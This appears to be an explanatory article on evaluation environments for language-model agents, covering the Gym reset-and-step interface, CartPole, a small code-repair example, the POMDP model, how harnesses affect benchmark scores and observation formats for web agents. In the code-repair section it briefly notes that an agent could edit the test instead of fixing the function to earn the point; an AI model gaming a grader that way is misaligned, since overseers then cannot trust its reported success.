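# Evaluation environments for language-model agents: interfaces, tasks and their limits

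## What an evaluation environment is

An evaluation environment is a constructed world in which researchers test an agent. It may be a folder of code with a bug in it, a working copy of a shopping website, or a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. Whoever builds it decides what information the agent receives, what the agent can do, what it has to achieve and what counts as success.

A language-model agent consists of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) and a harness, ordinary software that passes text to the model, keeps a history and carries out the commands the model writes. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can affect and observe. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for building environments instead of using the real world: real trials are expensive,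 can do damage, may expose private data, and cannot restart from exactly the same point.

### How it differs from an exam

The older way to test a language model is to give it a fixed list of questions and mark the answers. Question 17 is the same whatever the model wrote for question 16, and the marker needs only an answer key. An agent's actions, however, change what comes next. If it deletes a file at step 3, the file is gone at step 4, and a program that needed it crashes with an error message that other agents in the test may never see. A test of agents therefore has to assess a sequence of decisions as well as the text a model produces, as *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) argues.

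Mind2Web and WebArena, two web tests from 2023, differ in whether the agent acts on a working website. Mind2Web uses logs of people using real websites and compares each operation the model predicts with the one in the log. A model that would have reached the same page through a different menu gets no credit for that step. WebArena runs functioning websites, lets the agent navigate them, and then checks whether the task was completed.

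The cart-and-pole problem has too many action sequences for anyone to write an answer key. The agent chooses between two buttons at each of up to 500 steps, which gives $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, possible sequences. A designer can instead write one rule for computing the next state from the current one and another for scoring.

### Reset and step

The standard form for such rules comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put a varied collection of test problems behind a common interface with two main calls, `reset` and `step`. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out the one action it is given and returns what happened.

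OpenAI Gym standardised the environment and deliberately left the agent's design open. Any program that accepts an observation and produces an action can serve as the agent, which is part of why a language model could later replace a small neural network. Gym also gave every environment a version number, as in CartPole-v1, because results from before and after a change are not comparable.

Gym's successor is Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit announced in October 2022, maintains. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe `step` as the only way to move the simulation forward. In Python, a complete test run looks like this:

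```python
obs, info = env.reset(seed=42)
total, over = 0, False
while not over:
    action = agent(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    total += reward
    over = terminated or truncated
```

The seed fixes the random numbers so that the same start can be repeated. The `reward` is a number, `info` holds extra details for debugging, and the two flags show why the episode stopped. An episode is one run from `reset` to stop, and a trajectory is the full record of its observations and actions. The convention is still in use. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for fast parallel training, returns the same five values from `step` and uses CartPole in its first code sample.

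### Two environments, step by step

CartPole goes back to a control problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. A free hinge attaches an upright pole to a cart on a frictionless track. In the version described in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two actions, 0 to push the cart left and 1 to push it right, always with the same force. Every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

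For comparison, take an invented code-repair environment, small enough to print whole. It is a folder with two files. The first, `calc.py`, should add two numbers and subtracts them:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return a - b
```

The second, `test_calc.py`, holds a test:

```python
from calc import add

def test_add():
    assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

The agent may send any command to the computer's command line, and it receives the printed output as its observation. When it considers the job done, it sends the word `submit`. The environment then runs the test a final time and gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure. This grader has an obvious flaw, since the agent could edit the test instead of the function. The episode stops after 20 commands without a submission.

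The opening of one episode in each:

| | CartPole | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| `reset` returns | `[0.0274, -0.0061, 0.0359, 0.0197]` | "The test in test_calc.py fails. Change calc.py so that it passes." |
| First action | `1` (push right) | `pytest -q` (run the tests) |
| `step` returns | `[0.0273, 0.1885, 0.0363, -0.2614]` | a failure report |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Terminated, truncated | False, False | False, False |
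| Best possible total | 500 | 1 |

The CartPole values are real output for seed 42, taken from the Farama Foundation's *Vectorize*. The pole starts out leaning about 2° to the right (0.0359 radians), and the agent pushes the cart right to bring it back under the pole. The cart's velocity rises from about zero to 0.19, and the pole's angular velocity goes from slightly positive to −0.26, so the pole has begun to swing back towards upright. Position and angle have hardly changed. Each step covers a fiftieth of a second, and the program updates position and angle using the old velocities, so a push changes the velocities at once but affects the position and angle one step later. The new position is 0.02740 + 0.02 × (−0.0061) = 0.02727. The next angle will be 0.0363 + 0.02 × (−0.2614) = 0.0310 radians whichever way the agent pushes now.

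In the code-repair episode the first command brings back this report, in the format that pytest's *Get Started* documents (pytest is a widely used testing tool for Python):

```
F                                                      [100%]
========================= FAILURES ==========================
_________________________ test_add __________________________

    def test_add():
>       assert add(2, 3) == 5
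E       assert -1 == 5
E        +  where -1 = add(2, 3)

test_calc.py:4: AssertionError
================== short test summary info ==================
FAILED test_calc.py::test_add - assert -1 == 5
1 failed in 0.12s
```

The function returned −1 where the test expected 5. A sensible agent now looks at the function with `cat calc.py`, which prints the two lines of the file, minus sign included. It corrects the sign with `sed -i 's/a - b/a + b/' calc.py`, a command that replaces one piece of text with another and prints nothing at all. The observation after the decisive action of the episode is thus an empty string. The agent runs the tests again:

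```
.                                                      [100%]
1 passed in 0.12s
```

The agent sends `submit`, the environment reruns the test, and `step` returns a reward of 1 with `terminated` set to True. The agent took five actions and earned its only point on the last one.

A CartPole episode with an untrained agent usually ends in failure. In *Simulating the CartPole environment*, Liu (2019) had a program choose actions at random and printed every observation. On the last step, the pole's angle went from 0.194 radians to 0.216, which ended the episode because the limit is about 0.209 (12°). The average score over 10,000 such episodes was 22.25, in an older version of the environment that capped episodes at 200 steps.

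### Two ways for an episode to end

The original Gym had a single flag, `done`, for every kind of ending. Gymnasium has separate flags for termination and truncation. *Termination* means the environment has reached a state that ends the episode, such as a fallen pole. *Truncation* means time ran out on an episode that could otherwise have continued. Towers and colleagues explain the difference with a racing game. If crossing the finish line after the last lap counts as termination, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If crossing the line counts as truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

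The distinction matters most in training. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step they move that estimate towards a target:

$$
y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if terminated} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent has learned to balance the pole indefinitely. The value of its future rewards is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. When the time limit ends the episode at step 500, the correct target is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1 instead, so the agent learns far too low a value for a balanced pole.

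This mistake was common. Deep Q-network (DQN) is a well-known algorithm of this type, and the Farama Foundation reported in a 2023 post that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly. Gym already recorded the reason for stopping in `info`, but few people looked there. From version 0.26 on, `step` returned five values instead of four, a change meant to make old code fail visibly so that people would fix it.

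In a pure test the agent learns nothing, so the formula isn't needed, but the flags still help in interpreting results. Their meaning differs between the two examples. In CartPole, truncation at step 500 is the best possible outcome and termination is always a failure. In the code-repair environment, termination means that the agent submitted something, good or bad, and truncation means that it used up its 20 commands without submitting. The Farama Foundation counts a deadline as termination when it is part of the task, and says the time remaining should then be part of the state. On that reading, if the instruction tells the agent that it has 20 commands, running out of them is termination rather than truncation.

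### The mathematical model

Researchers usually describe all this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, with no need to know how the current state came about. "Partially observable" means that the agent may receive less than the full state. The model has roots outside AI: Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to bear on the problem of choosing actions in such a setting. Towers and colleagues write it as a tuple

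$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \Omega, O, \mu).$$

The parts, with both examples mapped onto them, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | CartPole | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | possible states | all values of the four numbers | contents of every file, running processes, the clock, the last output |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | possible actions | 0 and 1 | any command line, or `submit` |
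| $T(s,a)$ | transition: probabilities of each next state | equations of motion, no chance involved | the operating system executing the command |
| $R(s,a,s')$ | reward | 1 per step | 1 if the test passes after `submit`, otherwise 0 |
| $\Omega$ | possible observations | the same four numbers | any text |
| $O(s)$ | observation: probabilities of each observation in a state | the state itself | the last output only |
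| $\mu$ | probabilities of each starting state | each number uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 | always the same folder |

In these terms, `reset` draws a state $s$ from $\mu$ and returns an observation drawn from $O(s)$. Calling `step` with action $a$ draws the next state $s'$ from $T(s,a)$, then returns an observation drawn from $O(s')$ and the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The stopping flags have no counterpart in the tuple, which defines a process that runs forever. An ending is usually represented as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward.

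CartPole is partially observable only in a formal sense, because its four numbers are the whole physical state and a good policy can act on the latest observation alone. If the two velocities were removed, the agent would have to compare successive positions to work out which way the pole was falling. In the code-repair environment, the observation leaves out much of the state, so many different states can produce the same observation. The failure report above, with its −1 where 5 should be, would look the same if the faulty line were `return -1`, and the agent has to run another command to find out which state it is in. After the silent `sed` command, the agent also has to remember what it did, because the observation contains no trace of it.

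For this reason Li and colleagues define the agent's policy over its entire history. The history $h_t$ at step $t$ lists every observation, action and reward since the reset, through the newest observation. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each next action. They also let the observation depend on the action as well as the state, which suits a command line better because the output depends on what the agent typed. The mapping in the table gets the same effect by counting the last output as part of the state. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$. A test usually reports a simpler estimate, the average total reward over a number of episodes. The 22.25 for random play in CartPole is such an average. In the code-repair environment, where every episode's total reward is 0 or 1, the average is the success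 rate.

The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* acknowledges that even Gymnasium's own environment class doesn't match the theory perfectly. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that many modern environments, particularly those with language, memory or tools, violate the Markov assumption. Whether they do depends largely on what counts as the state. If $\mathcal{S}$ includes the whole disk, every running process and the clock, the assumption holds for the code-repair folder, but nobody can write $\mathcal{S}$ down. Even running the tests changes the state, because pytest leaves cache files in the folder. A programmer can write out every entry in the table for CartPole in a few dozen lines, but for code repair the tuple works more as a checklist of what a designer has to decide.

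Luo and colleagues also split the tuple into an environment and a task, which is useful for testing. The environment consists of the states, actions and transitions. The task adds the reward, the starting states and the horizon, which determines when to stop. The same folder could be used for a different task, such as writing documentation for `add`, by changing only the instruction and the grader.

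### From Atari to desktops

The first widely shared environments were games and physics simulations. The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) ran Atari 2600 games in an emulator, and the MuJoCo physics engine (2012) simulated robots. Gym's first release in 2016 included both, along with CartPole and similar control tasks, the game of Go, and exercises such as reversing a sequence of symbols. Over the same decade, reinforcement learning reached or passed human level in Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In all of these environments, the designers fixed the possible actions in advance, and a program computed every consequence.

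In text games, the agent's observations and actions are both written in words. TextWorld, which Microsoft researchers released in 2018, generates small text adventures in which the player types commands such as "open fridge" and reads a description of the result. ALFWorld (2020) does something similar for household chores and pairs each text version with a simulated 3D home. A game program still determines what each command does and accepts only a limited set of commands.

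The next environments used software that people work with. Yehudai and colleagues trace web environments from simplified simulations to WebShop (2022), which covers online shopping from search to checkout, and then to the functioning sites of WebArena. SWE-bench (2023) is a full-size version of the code-repair example. The instruction is a real problem report from GitHub, the site where programmers share code; the starting state is the complete project the report came from; and the grader is a set of tests. Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line. OSWorld (2024) has the agent operate an entire desktop computer through its graphical interface, while AppWorld, from the same year, has agents work across applications by writing code. Li and colleagues see these environments as a break from older simulators, which had predefined states and actions and fixed dynamics, because the newer ones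 are more open-ended and rely on language and tools.

Early scores on these tests are now mostly of historical interest. Gaia (2023), a set of real-world questions that require web browsing and other tools, is a typical case. Agents saturated its easier part. Its successor, Gaia2 (2025), uses a simulated phone with email, messaging and a calendar, and adds time limits and ambiguous requests.

Some environments for language-model agents still use Gym's interface. Yehudai and colleagues list several "Gym-like" environments, among them BrowserGym for websites, SWE-Gym for code and MLGym for machine-learning research. A shared interface does not by itself make balancing a pole and repairing a program the same kind of test. As in 2016, the interface also leaves everything on the agent's side of the call unspecified.

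## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

In the reset-and-step loop, the line `action = agent(obs)` stands for everything the agent does. When the agent uses a language model, that line stands for the whole harness too, and people disagree about how much of the harness belongs to the agent and how much to the test.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. $C$ builds the text the model reads, called its context. $U$ executes the model's action, collects the observation and updates the records. $T$ determines when to stop. Write $x$ for the task, $m$ for the model and $z_t$ for the harness's records at turn $t$. One turn is then

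$$c_t = C(x, z_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, z_{t+1}) = U(z_t, a_t),$$

and $T$ checks $z_{t+1}$ to see whether the episode is over. The model contributes only the middle term, the probability of each reply given the context. It sees only what $C$ selected from the history, so the same model in two harnesses gives two different policies.

Many papers call the harness a scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. An "evaluation harness", by contrast, is a program that hands out tasks and collects scores.

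### One turn through a harness

Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, comes with a reference harness called Terminus 2 that works with any model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it instructs the model to reply in JSON, a text format for structured data, with four fields. After the failed test in the code-repair folder, a simplified reply might be:

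```json
{
  "analysis": "add(2, 3) returned -1. The function may subtract.",
  "plan": "Look at calc.py.",
  "commands": ["cat calc.py"],
  "task_complete": false
}
```

Before the model can write this, the harness has to assemble a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task and the history so far. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long episode the harness shortens the history, either by dropping old entries or by having a model summarise them. The harness then parses the model's reply, here by extracting `cat calc.py` from the `commands` field. One missing bracket can make the reply unreadable. Some harnesses then repair it, some send back an error message, and in others the turn is lost.

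Next the harness sends the command to the computer, collects the output and formats it. It may cut a long listing or add the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. In the code-repair episode, where the decisive `sed` command printed nothing, adding "exit code 0" would confirm that the command ran without an error, though not that it changed anything. Last, the harness stops if the model has set `task_complete` to true or the turns have run out.

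### Two places to draw the line

Each of these steps could count as the agent's equipment or as a condition of the test. Here is one mishap for each, with both readings:

| Step | Mishap | Harness as part of the agent | Harness as part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | It never mentions `submit` | The developer wrote bad instructions | The task is defective |
| Shorten the history | The failure report drops out | The agent forgot | Every agent faces this memory limit |
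| Parse the reply | A bracket is missing | The agent made an invalid move | The interface is too strict |
| Run the command | `pytest` hits a one-second limit | The agent was impatient | The environment has a time limit |
| Format the output | Only the last line comes back | The agent discarded evidence | The environment is partially observable |
| Check for a stop | The episode ends after a reply with no command | The agent gave up | The test cut the agent off |

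The score measures a model under fixed conditions if the test's designer sets all six steps. If the agent's developer controls them, the score measures a product, and a weaker model with careful software around it may beat a stronger one. By the usual convention, the agent includes the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) follows this convention and has the model propose an action and the harness manage its execution, while the environment and the success criteria lie outside both.

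CartPole needs no such convention because whatever computes the 0 or 1 is the agent, with nothing to parse and no history to shorten. When a language model plays, someone has to write code that prints the four numbers as text and turns "push it to the right" into a 1, so the six steps apply again.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests agents on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place from Gym. To take part, a developer supplies a function `run(input)` that receives a task and returns the answers (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). HAL calls the agent once per task, rather than once per step as a Gym-style test program does, so the whole loop, including the check for stopping, runs on the agent's side.

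Even a clear interface doesn't fully separate the agent from the environment. In AssistantBench, one of HAL's benchmarks, agents are supposed to return a blank if they cannot find the answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Models sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer. The grader scored the explanation as the answer, which lowered accuracy for a reason that is hard to call a weakness of the model.

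A harness can also change the starting state, so runs that count as attempts at the same task may begin under different conditions. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one task where CORE-Agent, the harness built for the benchmark, had links to the data that pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty, searched the web for the scientific paper's results and submitted the wrong number. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the broken links, repaired them and passed. In two other harnesses, the program crashed on the same task because a folder path was too long, and GPT-5.4 solved that problem.

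### Hard cases

Suppose the agent in the code-repair folder saves a file, `notes.txt`, with the line "the bug is the minus sign in calc.py". The file is part of the environment, because it is on the environment's disk and the agent can change it only through commands. But it serves the same purpose as the history the harness keeps. Whether the file counts as agent or environment doesn't affect the score within one episode, but it matters at `reset`. If `reset` restores the folder, the note disappears and the next attempt starts fresh. If the harness keeps its notes somewhere `reset` doesn't reach, the second attempt starts with the answer, and an average over ten episodes no longer estimates the chance of solving the task on a first attempt. Whoever runs the test therefore has to specify which memory survives `reset`.

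A second model that checks the work is usually part of the agent, even though it resembles a grader. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a manager, an executor and an auditor. The executor does one piece of the task and then loses its memory of how it did it. The auditor inspects the result with read-only tools, and the manager records as complete only what the auditor has confirmed. With one model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the success rate on the 114 computer tasks of WeaveBench rose from 51.8% in plain Claude Code to 80.7%. The auditor counts as part of the agent because its verdict influences what the agent does next and has no direct effect on the score. If the auditor had been a stronger model, though, the 80.7% would have been weak evidence of Qwen's ability. *MedicalHarness* addresses this problem by requiring extra model calls, such as those that summarise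 the history, to use the same model and count towards the episode's budget.

Some retries are harmless, but others can decide the result. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran other developers' harnesses, it added retries for requests to the model that timed out, which only addresses a technical failure. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reran attempts that had crashed but never wrong answers. Rerunning wrong answers would change what is measured, because an agent that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. An agent may run the visible tests, see a failure and try again, as programmers do, but the harness must not use the hidden grader's results to choose among attempts. Nadgir and colleagues calculated the effect of such a choice on CORE-Bench. Picking a harness that had succeeded on each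 task gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 100%, compared with 89.7% for its best single harness.

Automatic retries can also hide the ability a test is meant to measure. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated 1,040 tasks with imitation online services, such as email, that return a random error on 25% of calls. Recovery from these errors is worth up to a fifth of the score. If the errors are independent, a harness that silently repeats a failed call up to twice lets only $0.25^3$, or 1.6%, of calls reach the model as failures. The model then gets credit for recoveries made by the harness. In the published results, every model and every harness recovered from 100% of the errors, so this part of the score did not distinguish between them.

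Then there is the harness that comes from the model's own maker. Developers can train a model to work well in their own harness, and it becomes doubtful whether the two are separate things at all. WeaveBench's official results, which Ma and colleagues reprint, include two models in the same four harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
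| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 each lose more than half their score in the rival company's harness. Their scores are close in the two independent harnesses, with Claude two tasks ahead in one and GPT-5.5 four ahead in the other. A company may also have more than one harness. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

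### How much the harness changes scores

*ClawEnvKit* has one of the larger comparisons, testing eight full harnesses against a bare ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. All of them used Claude Haiku 4.5. The loop averaged 53.3 out of 100, while the harnesses ranged from 53.2 for PicoClaw to 69.0 for NemoClaw, a gain of 15.7 points over the loop. The paper states that all eight harnesses beat the loop, but PicoClaw scored slightly lower. NemoClaw also followed the safety rules less often, in 87.5% of runs compared with 95.4% for the loop.

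A separate comparison covered eight models from four families (Claude, GPT, GLM and MiniMax), and their scores ran from 43.6 to 58.8. Changing the harness thus moved the score about as much as changing the model, and a small model in the best harness scored ten points above the best of the eight. But Li, Li and colleagues didn't run every model in every harness, so we can't tell whether NemoClaw would have raised GPT-5.4's score as much as it raised Haiku's.

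The CORE-Bench results suggest that a model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it runs in. In December 2025 the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, which rose to 95% after corrections to the grading. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. The team was unsure why. Anthropic might have tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

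Later results fit the second explanation badly. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found that the still newer Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a gap far too large to be due to chance. According to the logs, part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, against 1% in Codex CLI. When it did so because the original code had failed, it was right only about half the time. For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to under eight, though the tasks had been revised and the reasoning settings were different.

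Starace preregistered a comparison of three harnesses and five models on GAIA's questions, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points, or 14 if runs that failed because of a software defect count as wrong. He had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness, but the prediction failed on those questions. However, half of his 30 combinations were incomplete, and the ReAct baseline had different tools from the other two harnesses, so the tools may account for some of the gap.

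Other experiments find that the harness affects success much less. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. A given model's success rate differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

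Two comparisons of harness and model effects also disagree. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding test, *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a spread of 27.4 points between harnesses and 29.4 between models. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives figures of 4.9 and 16.8. These spreads depend heavily on the lowest score, and a harness can score badly for mundane reasons. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The harness effect therefore has no single size. Large effects occur mostly in particular pairings of model and harness, and nobody can yet predict which pairings will produce them.

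### One harness for all, or the best for each

Some testers put every model in the same harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), runs all models in Terminus 2, with a command line and no special tools, "to ensure a fair comparison". As in any controlled experiment, if only the model changes, the model explains the difference in results. HAL began from the same idea. Kapoor and colleagues found that four or more of their models had been run in the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks. To fill the gap, they ran nine models a total of 21,730 times, which cost about $40,000.

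Testing every model in the same harness measures how well each one works in that harness, and the choice of harness can determine the ranking. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by almost 49 points in CORE-Agent but lost to it by 2.5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. A more general harness doesn't solve this. The general-purpose harness from Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) cost less than the specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it did worse than CORE-Agent in 9 of 12 runs and worse than the specialised coding harness in 11 of 12. The HAL team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, but wrote after the Opus 4.5 result that this might no longer be true. HAL now lists 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

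The alternative is to give each model the best harness available. This measures what a user could get out of the model today, and it is more relevant to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because a poor harness can hide them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR never ran models in Claude Code or Codex, and so missed progress that came from better harnesses.

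In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared the two products with its own general-purpose harnesses and estimated the uncertainty by recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of resamples, so neither harness was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that people use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR notes that its connection to both products was still rough, and that a model specially trained for Codex might have done better there. The models are also old by now. Still, the model maker's harness is evidently not always the best one, so finding the best one requires testing several.

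That search is the weak point of the best-harness approach. Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers who tune a harness against a public benchmark may fit it to its quirks. A popular model also gets more attempts than an obscure one, and so has more chances at a lucky run.

Terminal-Bench scores the model and harness together, so it doesn't have to decide whether the harness belongs to the agent or the environment. Each leaderboard entry names both because, as Epoch AI explains, the harness can affect results so much. Some harnesses adjust how much the model reasons, in ways the tester can't control. Epoch AI's own ranking keeps only the best-scoring pair for each model, which brings back the search problem.

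Comparing scores for model-harness pairs can also be misleading. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares developers' own Terminal-Bench scores with its results on new tasks. Kimi K2.6 ran in Terminus 2 both times, and its score fell from 66.7% to 57.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 67.9% to 50.0%, but it also moved from its developer's harness to Terminus 2 and from maximum to high reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new tasks.

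Running every model in several harnesses answers both questions. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered files, pairs nine models with five harnesses and scores all 45 combinations on the files they leave behind. Cost limits this approach. One pass through HAL's most expensive benchmark, a set of web tasks, cost over $450 on average, so running 45 combinations on it would cost more than $20,000 before any repeats.

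The results also go out of date quickly. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and most of the changes affect prompts, tools and context handling. Snorkel AI therefore lists the harness version and reasoning effort for each entry on one of its coding leaderboards, whereas Gym needed version numbers only for its environments. GPT-6 Astra, for example, appears on that leaderboard with both Codex 0.153.3 and Codex 0.159.2.

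## Observations: what the agent is shown

A harness can pass on only what the environment returns, and how much the format of that observation matters depends on the agent. In CartPole it hardly matters, because an agent trained from scratch learns what each of the four numbers means, whatever its position or unit. A language model usually gets no practice in a test's format before the test begins, so it has to interpret the observation using what it learned from its training data. The same situation can therefore be easy to follow in one format and almost unreadable in another.

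### The main forms

Take an invented order for two desk lamps. On the shop's web page there is a quantity field, a button for sending the order, and a cookie notice that covers the button. A command-line program would report the order as terminal text, meaning whatever the program prints:

```
desk lamp   x2   not sent
```

A web service that the agent calls as a tool would more likely return structured data, in which every value has a name:

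```json
{"item": "desk lamp", "quantity": 2, "sent": false}
```

Both are short and exact, but they omit anything their programmer didn't think to include. For example, neither includes a cookie notice, though an agent that works this way has no button to click.

The page source is the HTML code from which the browser draws the page:

```html
<label for="q">Quantity</label>
<input id="q" type="number" value="2">
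<button class="btn btn-primary mt-2">Send order</button>
<div style="position:fixed; bottom:0; z-index:9">We use cookies</div>
```

The source contains nearly everything, including the `z-index` that puts the notice on top of the button, but most of it is useless for the task. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives an example from a real application where one form field, for a weight in kilograms, takes over 100 lines.

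Browsers and operating systems also produce an accessibility tree, a labelled list of screen elements meant for screen readers and similar software. As text, it might look like this:

```
[12] spinbutton 'Quantity' value='2'
[13] button 'Send order'
[14] StaticText 'We use cookies'
```

The 100-line weight field shrinks to a few lines in this form, but the notice becomes one more line in the list, with no sign that it covers anything. The tree also depends on the page's labels, and many commercial sites leave some elements unlabelled. There is no standard way to print the tree either. *Thinking vs. Doing*, a 2025 paper on web agents, describes a rich version, which records that a button opens a menu, and a simple version, which gives only the button's name. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that the usual clean-up removes unlabelled containers, so grouped elements collapse into a flat list.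 On a page with ten products, the agent may then see ten "Add to cart" buttons and have to work out which product each one belongs to.

A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, including any notice that covers a button. It has no element numbers, so the agent has to point by coordinates, and it shows only what fits on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent reading screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down, while one reading the page source or accessibility tree may have the button in its first observation. *WebArena* (2023) has an option that limits every format to the visible part of the page, which removes this difference and saves space.

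Set-of-marks prompting draws a numbered box around each element that the agent can use. A text list often accompanies the picture, in a style like that of *SCUBA* (2025), a test on Salesforce's business software:

```
[0] <input Quantity/>
[1] <button Send order/>
```

Numbered boxes drawn around the elements in a screenshot let the agent name a number instead of estimating coordinates. But the boxes clutter the picture, and they don't help when the exact position inside an element matters, as it does on a slider.

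### What they cost

The number of tokens that terminal text and structured data use depends on what the program prints, from a dozen or so for the lamp order to many thousands for a long build log. For web pages, *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the input on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists. With GPT-5.1, the input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the accessibility tree, 7,446 with the tree and a screenshot, and 56,653 with the HTML. Adding the screenshot took about 730 tokens, while using HTML instead of the tree made the input more than eight times as long. Over 15 steps, the limit for an episode in that experiment, the input comes to about 850,000 tokens with the HTML and about 100,000 with the tree. Marks use as many tokens as a screenshot plus the list of elements.

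Some pages are far larger. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites raw page structures of up to 800,000 tokens. A complete desktop is larger still. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that the raw accessibility tree in *OSWorld*, their desktop test, contains millions of tokens. They kept only visible, usable elements and five properties of each, and about 90% of observations then fit within 6,000 tokens.

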